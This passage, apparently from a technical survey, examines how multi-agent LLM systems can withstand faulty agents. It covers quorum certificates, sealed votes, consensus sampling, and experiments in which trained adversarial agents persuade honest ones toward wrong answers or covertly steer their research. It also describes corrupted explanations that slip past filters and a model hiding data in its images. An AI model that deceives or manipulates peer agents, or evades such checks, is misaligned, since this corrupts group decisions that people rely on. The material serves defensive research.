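A protocol can fail in this way even when no agent changes its mind. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which 2f + 1 signatures certify a verdict on a claim, together with a summary of the reasoning behind it. While checking the protocol, the researchers found an attack that violates none of their theorems. In a group of ten agents, five of the eight honest ones vote for "insufficient evidence" and three vote for "supported". The two faulty agents also vote for "supported", which makes the result a tie, and the published tie-breaking rule favours "supported". The five agents on that side have similar enough reasoning, and five signatures are enough when f = 2, so the protocol issues a valid certificate for the verdict that most of the honest agents rejected.

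Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. The classical overlap condition would also have stopped the attack, because it requires a quorum of seven, not five, in a group of ten with two faulty members.

They also tested whether a filter could detect agents that vote with the honest majority but give corrupted reasons. The filter converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and rejected those too far from the rest. When set to reject 5 percent of honest explanations, it caught at most 8 percent of the corrupted ones. A simpler comparison of the words used caught 38 to 80 percent, depending on the attack. The first filter failed because honest explanations differed more from one another than from the corrupted ones. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest explanations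 about twentyfold and made the corrupted ones stand out.

### Sealing votes before discussion

Another approach is to collect every agent's answer before any agent can read another's. A trusted program that runs the group can do this by withholding the answers until all of them have arrived. Without such a program, the agents can use a *commit-reveal* scheme, as *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does for auditors that check the reasoning of AI systems. Each auditor combines its vote with a random number and publishes the hash of the two. After the deadline, the auditors reveal their votes and random numbers, which anyone can check against the hashes. Without the random number, others could compute the hashes of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. An auditor that refuses to reveal its vote loses its deposit, which discourages auditors from looking at the other votes and then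 withdrawing their own.

Suppose seven agents must choose between 42 and 48. Two are faulty and support 48, while the five honest agents have all worked out the right answer, 42. In a sealed vote, 42 wins five to two. If the agents discuss the question first and the faulty agents persuade two honest ones, 48 wins four to three. Requiring a quorum of five votes would prevent that error, but the group would reach no decision because neither answer would have enough votes. If the faulty agents persuaded a third honest agent, 48 would win even under the quorum rule, with five votes.

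A protocol that uses sealed answers to guard against persuasion has to seal the agents' first answers. Secret ballots at the end of a debate stop agents from copying one another's final votes, but by then every agent has read the arguments. In DecentLLMs, workers cannot influence one another's answers, but every evaluator reads all the answers, so a persuasive worker can still influence the evaluators.

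Sealing also doesn't make errors independent. Huang and colleagues assume in their analysis that auditors err independently, but acknowledge that language models may make similar mistakes. Their payment rule treats a vote as correct if it agrees with the group's decision. In their numerical example, an auditor earns 6 units for such a vote and may lose 8 for a vote on the losing side. An auditor that expects the others to share a misconception therefore profits by voting for it, even without seeing their votes.

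The main drawback of sealing is that agents cannot correct one another's honest mistakes. Suppose that only two of the five honest agents have found 42, while the other three have mistakenly arrived at 48. The two faulty agents also vote for 48, so it wins a sealed vote five to two. In a discussion, the two correct agents could point out the mistake, and if all three accepted the correction, 42 would win five to two. Such corrections can make a large difference. In the exchange between Llama and DeepSeek-R1, reading the stronger model's solutions raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43 to 79 percent.

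Whether to seal votes depends on whether discussion corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose, for illustration, that a sealed vote would be right on 80 percent of questions, and that discussion corrects half of the remaining 20 percent, a gain of 10 points. Discussion then improves overall accuracy as long as it spoils fewer than one in eight of the answers that a sealed vote would have got right. A designer therefore has to measure both effects. Tests with honest agents can estimate how many answers discussion corrects, but the number it spoils also depends on how persuasive the adversary is.

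A group can also take a sealed vote, debate, and then vote again. If the result changes, the two votes show that the discussion had an effect, but not whether it corrected an error or caused one. The program could then refer the question to a person or an external check.

### Combining models that never read each other

Counting sealed votes works for short answers. It fails for long ones, such as an essay or a program, because two honest models will almost never write exactly the same text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, solve this by comparing probabilities instead of texts. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could produce, including text that another model wrote. Their method assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones:

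1. Pick one of the models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the output is not accepted, try again. After R attempts, return no answer.

Suppose there are three models, at least two of which are safe. The two safe models answer 42 with probability 0.9 and 48 with probability 0.1. The faulty one always answers 48. If the sampled output is 42, the models' two lowest probabilities for it are 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45, while all three average 0.6. The method therefore accepts 42 with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. For 48, the averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so the method accepts it with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A single attempt returns 42 in 45 percent of cases, 48 in 10 percent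 and no answer in 45 percent. Using the output of a randomly chosen model would give 48 in 40 percent of cases.

The probability of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average for the s safest models. In a single attempt, the probability of returning a particular output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't be higher than the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Adding this bound over R attempts gives the factor R. Allowing more attempts makes an answer more likely but weakens the guarantee.

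Models cannot persuade one another under this method, because each assigns its probabilities without first reading another's output. Kalai and colleagues call their problem "more forgiving" than the Byzantine generals' because the models do not have to agree. With s set to one, the bound on risk holds even if only one model is safe, but the faulty models can then prevent the group from ever answering. Guaranteeing that the method also returns answers requires a safe majority whose probabilities overlap sufficiently.

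The need for this overlap is the main practical obstacle. Two ordinary language models can assign such different probabilities to the same long text that the method would almost always return nothing. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, but an ordinary vote can often handle those. In the example with 42 and 48, a majority vote with one answer from each model would be wrong 19 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for consensus sampling with unlimited attempts.

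A test of the method on images used three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It returned no image for 37 percent of prompts when allowed one attempt, but returned an image for every prompt when allowed four. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model, so their probabilities overlapped completely, and because the dishonest source assigned a probability of one to its own image, which made that image easy to recognize.

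The method also depends on truthful probabilities. If a faulty model could submit a harmful text and report a very low probability for it, the average of all three probabilities would fall to the level of the lowest two. The ratio would then be close to one, and the method would accept the text. One trusted operator therefore has to run all the models or obtain their probabilities in some other reliable way. Even with truthful probabilities, if the safe models share a misconception, such as that 2,047 is prime, they all give the false answer a high probability and the method returns it.

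*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to reduce how often it returns nothing. In one version, if every attempt fails, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to return nothing or choose a rejected output. To choose, it takes the outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them, and returns the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum. Those probabilities may come from the faulty models. In the example with three models, if the program had sampled and rejected 42 and 48, it would compare 0.9 for 42 with 1.0 for 48 and return 48.

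## Tests with a faulty agent that argues persuasively

Sealed votes and consensus sampling work because agents answer before they read one another's arguments. When a group discusses a question, its safety depends on how many honest agents a faulty one can convince. Most experiments described so far could not measure this, because their faulty agents replayed stored answers, inserted advertisements or pushed for extreme numbers. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues instead trained a faulty agent to argue.

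### One persuader among four agents

The group had three honest agents and one faulty one, the smallest group that can tolerate one faulty agent under the one-third limit. The honest agents ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and the faulty agent ran a model less than half that size. The group debated 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times each. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round every agent gave an answer with a short argument. The faulty agent argued for one particular wrong option on each question. After the last round, the honest agents submitted their final answers.

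The honest agents' final answers were right 69 percent of the time without an attack, but only 25 percent of the time with a persuasive faulty agent in the group. These figures exclude the faulty agent's own answers, so it could lower them only by influencing what the honest agents concluded.

Even simple arguments could persuade an honest agent. On one question, the task was to sum the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and an honest agent had correctly chosen 10. The faulty agent wrote that the numbers add up to 12. The honest agent replied that it agreed with this calculation and switched to 12.

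The results also give a rough measurement of e, the number of honest agents that endorse a false answer. In at least 68 percent of the debates, two or more of the three honest agents ended up choosing the false answer that the faulty agent had argued for. With the faulty agent's own vote, that makes at least three votes, the classical quorum for four agents, so a quorum vote after the discussion would have certified the false answer. Some of these honest agents might have chosen the same answer without an attack, but e includes errors from any cause.

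The prompt made persuasion easier by telling one of the three honest agents that it was "extremely suggestible" and preferred other agents' answers to its own. This agent cannot account for the whole result. The three averaged 25 percent, so the other two must have averaged at most 38 percent, even if this one never finished with a right answer. The suggestible agent may still have contributed to the others' mistakes, because once it switched, they saw two agents supporting the false answer.

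The honest agents also had little room to check anything, because the prompt said each argument had to be one to three sentences long. Agents that reason at length before answering might do better.

The same small model did much less damage without the persuasion training. When Ju and colleagues only instructed it to mislead the group, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69 to 61 percent. The trained persuader was also effective on four sets of questions it had never practised on. Accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent on medical licensing questions and from 75 to 22 percent on logical reasoning.

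### Filters against a persuader

Ju and colleagues repeated the debates with adapted versions of three defences: the trimming filter; SAC, in which each agent scores the answers it receives; and CP-WBFT, which favours confident agents. They also trained the honest agents to resist persuasion. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in the debates and the share of number games that ended in agreement.

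| Defence | Debate, no attack | Debate, persuader | Number game, no attack | Number game, persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% | 46% | 14% |
| Trimming filter | 68% | 46% | Not tested | 23% |
| SAC | 68% | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| CP-WBFT | 68% | 32% | 72% | 14% |
| Resistance training | 71% | 69% | Not tested | Not tested |

Multiple-choice options have no order, so the debate version of the trimming filter counts each answer's supporters. Each honest agent ignores the disagreeing neighbour whose answer has the fewest. The filter is likely to remove a persuader that stands alone. But once the persuader has convinced one other agent, its answer has two supporters, and the filter may instead remove a lone agent that is right. This probably explains why trimming did better than the other two filters but still left accuracy 22 points below its level without an attack.

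CP-WBFT failed even though the test removed its best-known weakness, which is that a faulty agent can simply claim to be certain. The program calculated each agent's confidence from the probability that the agent's model assigned to its chosen answer, instead of asking the agent to report it.

SAC has no such loophole, but a convincing argument can still earn a high score from the agent that reads it.

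### Blocking agreement on a number

In the number game, three honest agents start at random positions from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to reach the same one. Their prompts make one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. The faulty agent tries to stop them from agreeing, so the game tests liveness, not whether agents can be persuaded to believe something false.

The trained adversary reduced the rate of agreement from 46 to 14 percent. Much of this drop required little skill, since an adversary that always proposed whichever end of the scale was farther from the honest agents' average reduced the rate to 24 percent. SAC lowered agreement from 46 to 25 percent even when nobody attacked. CP-WBFT raised it to 72 percent without an attack but made no difference against the trained adversary.

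Adding honest agents did not remove the problem. With eight honest agents and one faulty one, well below the one-third limit on faulty agents, the group agreed within 50 rounds in 38 percent of games, compared with 55 percent without an attack.

Ju and colleagues tried the adversary, without further training, on six other models, and some withstood it much better than others. Agreement fell from 96 to 21 percent among Qwen2.5-32B agents, but only from 94 to 75 percent among Gemma-3-12B agents. Against Gemma, the adversary lowered agreement about as much as the five other adversaries in the test, which left it between 74 and 82 percent. Size does not explain the difference, since agreement fell less among Qwen2.5-14B agents, from 97 to 53 percent, than among the larger Qwen2.5-32B agents.

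The faulty agent's position in the network also mattered. In a star-shaped network, five agents communicate only with a sixth at the centre. When the faulty agent was at the centre, agreement fell from 24 to 2 percent. When it was at one of the points and a stubborn honest agent was at the centre, the group agreed in 88 percent of games, compared with 80 percent without an attack. A faulty agent at the end of a chain also did no harm, but groups in that network hardly ever agreed anyway.

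The star network results support limiting how many agents can read each message, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the honest agent at the centre was stubborn. A suggestible agent there might have passed the adversary's message on to everyone.

### How other persuaders fared in debates

An earlier paper, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested debates among three agents, one of which argued for a wrong answer over three rounds. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percent.

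That range includes the effect of the adversary's own vote, which is one of only three. The change between the first and last rounds better isolates the effect of discussion, because the adversary votes for the wrong answer in both. Among GPT-3.5 agents, majority-vote accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points on all four question sets. Among GPT-4o agents, it fell by about 6 points on two sets and rose by 3 and 9 points on the others. The GPT-4o agents also agreed with the adversary less often at the end than at the start.

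Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found a similar loss of 10 to 40 percent, while agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30 percent. Retrieved documents, even poor ones, could make the adversary's flawed arguments more credible. Like Amayuelas and colleagues, they found that more agents or more rounds did not reliably help. Simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help either.

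Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, trained a model to change the answer of a single listener, but it was also effective in a group. When Ju and colleagues placed it in their four-agent debates, it lowered the honest agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 69 to 43 percent. On 50 questions about common misconceptions, the subject it had been trained on, accuracy fell from 66 to 30 percent. The persuaders of Amayuelas and of Kraidia, which relied on prompts and on choosing the best of several drafts, left accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 58 and 56 percent.

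The main contrary result comes from *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of multi-agent debate. When three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, they manipulated the group's final answer in 28 percent of cases. But they rarely persuaded the honest agents. At most 3.26 percent of the honest agents' initially correct answers were wrong after the debate. The colluding agents were a majority, so they could succeed without persuading anyone. A fall in group accuracy in the other studies therefore does not by itself show that honest agents changed their minds.

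By comparison, the trained persuader in *Persuasion from Within* eliminated a net 63 percent of the honest agents' correct answers, while the same model without training eliminated about 11 percent. The low figure in *MADBench* may therefore reflect weak arguments, and the researchers suggest that better-crafted proposals and evidence might raise it. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and number of rounds, which may explain part of the gap.

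### Stronger honest agents

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, cites earlier research in which larger models and models built for step-by-step reasoning were harder to persuade. The GPT-4o results fit that pattern, but later tests show that capable models can still be persuaded in some settings.

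Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, compared GPT-4.1 with Llama-3.1-70B in three-agent debates where the adversary ran the same model as the honest agents. They counted how often at least one honest agent was wrong after five rounds, using only questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at the start. In another test, they kept the adversary but replaced one honest agent with an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family.

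| Group | GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents, same model | 8.7% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Two honest agents and an adversary, same model | 9.1% | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| One honest agent, adversary, honest gpt-oss-120b | 5.4% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

On mathematics, the adversary hardly affected GPT-4.1, while Llama's loss more than doubled. On science questions, however, GPT-4.1's loss rose from almost zero to 7.3 percent. The table may understate the adversary's effect, because three honest agents could lose a right answer in the group without an adversary, but only two could in the attacked group.

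The honest agent from another family reduced the losses in all three cases. Part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b itself, which counts as one of the two honest agents and may be harder to mislead. The result is still encouraging for mixed groups, because an honest agent that reasons differently can correct the other one, or at least join it in arguing against the adversary.

The number of honest agents may also explain why GPT-4o did worse in a different test. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), a persuader addressed one model at a time, with no other agent to support the right answer. Over three turns of misleading arguments, GPT-4o gave up 51 percent of its right answers on MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy fell from 56 to 27 percent. The questions and methods differ from those in the debate of Amayuelas and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

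Commercial models from 2026 can also influence one another when they work as equals. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two agents do research in parallel while sharing a forum and files. One agent had a hidden instruction to steer the other toward an unproductive line of research. On average, this raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction.

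The effect depended heavily on the pair of models. When both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was more than 62 points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no detectable effect as persuaders. They may still be able to persuade, because the measure includes runs in which a model declined to follow its instruction.

The experiment also cannot provide a value of e, because its two agents did not vote and changing research direction is not the same as accepting a false answer. It is probably easier to persuade an agent to change a research plan than its answer to a sum, since nobody can immediately check which research direction is better. The result does show that persuasion between agents also occurs in models with more than a few billion parameters.

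### Teaching agents to resist

The easiest way to make agents more resistant is to warn them. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) paired a leader running GPT-4o mini with an adviser that argued for a wrong formula for the pressure lost in a water pipe. Without a warning, the leader accepted the formula every time. When warned that the adviser might mislead it, the leader rejected the formula 47 percent of the time. When the researchers also dropped the instruction to be concise, the rejection rate rose to as much as 87 percent, perhaps because the leader then solved the problem itself before judging the advice.

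However, the researchers point out that a leader that rejects all advice would also do well on this test, because the only adviser was dishonest. Suspicion can hinder agreement in an honest group. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, groups of honest agents that were warned about malicious agents agreed less often than those that were reassured.

Ju and colleagues went further and trained the model itself. They took messages from debates under attack, had the honest model write several replies to each message, and compared those replies with the answer the same agent had given at that point in a debate without an attack. Training rewarded replies that kept this answer over replies that changed it.

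Training made the agents much more accurate under the attacks tested. Against the researchers' own persuader, the agents were right 69 percent of the time, up from 25 percent before training. Against the persuader of Bozdag and colleagues, which was not used in training, their accuracy rose from 43 to 68 percent, so they had learned something more general than how to recognize one opponent.

### What resistance may cost

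The training rewards agents for giving the answer they would have given without an attack, whether or not that answer is right. If an agent would have answered 48 and the correct answer is 42, the training favours 48. The training could teach agents to spot bad arguments, but it could also teach them to ignore anyone who disagrees, even when the other agent is offering a good correction.

The training has one safeguard against this. The reference answers come from debates rather than from agents working alone, so they include any corrections that agents accepted from honest colleagues. Accuracy without an attack also did not fall, at 69 percent before training and 71 percent after.

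This is some evidence against a large loss, but the test was not sensitive. All the honest agents ran the same model, and copies of one model often share their mistakes, so they may have had few corrections to offer each other. An agent that ignored its colleagues might then lose little, or even gain if they would mostly have changed its mind for the worse.

In debates that Nilayam and colleagues studied among three honest Llama agents, only 1.3 percent of answers changed from wrong to right in the first revision, while 11 percent changed to a wrong answer. A rule against changing answers would have looked like an improvement in this group. But when an honest gpt-oss-120b agent replaced one of the three, 27 percent of answers changed from wrong to right. Final accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 42 percent for the all-Llama group, although the higher figure includes the new agent's own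 answers. Agents that had learned never to change their answers would have missed most of this gain.

Stubbornness is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its diagnosis in only 1.3 percent of cases, yet it was among the least accurate of the three and frequently persuaded one of the others.

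A fair test of resistance training would measure how agents respond to both good and bad arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* does this for models without such training. After three turns of arguments for the right answer, GPT-4o corrected 85 percent of its mistakes, raising its accuracy from 56 to 94 percent. Misleading arguments lowered its accuracy to 27 percent. A model that never changed its answers would have stayed at 56 percent in both cases.

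We can use these figures to work out when openness to persuasion is worth the risk. If a share p of questions comes with misleading arguments and the rest with correct ones, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is 94 − 66p percent, which is higher than 56 percent as long as p is below about 0.57. So if attacks are rare, a model open to every argument does better on average than one that ignores them all. But average accuracy is a poor guide when an adversary can target the questions on which a mistake does the most harm.

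Selective resistance would be better than either extreme. Training could aim for it directly by rewarding agents both for keeping right answers under attack and for giving up wrong ones when a colleague offers a valid correction. This would require questions with known answers, which the method of Ju and colleagues does not need. Designers would also need to test the trained agents in mixed groups, where agents have more to teach one another. Ju and colleagues did not measure how often their trained agents accepted valid corrections.

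The persuader had learned to attack undefended agents, and Ju and colleagues used it against the filters and the trained agents without retraining it. A real attacker might be able to practise against the defended group or a copy of it. The accuracy of 69 percent therefore describes how the trained agents fare against two existing persuaders, and a persuader trained against those agents might do better. Until someone tests such a persuader, the result cannot justify a low value of e in the quorum conditions.
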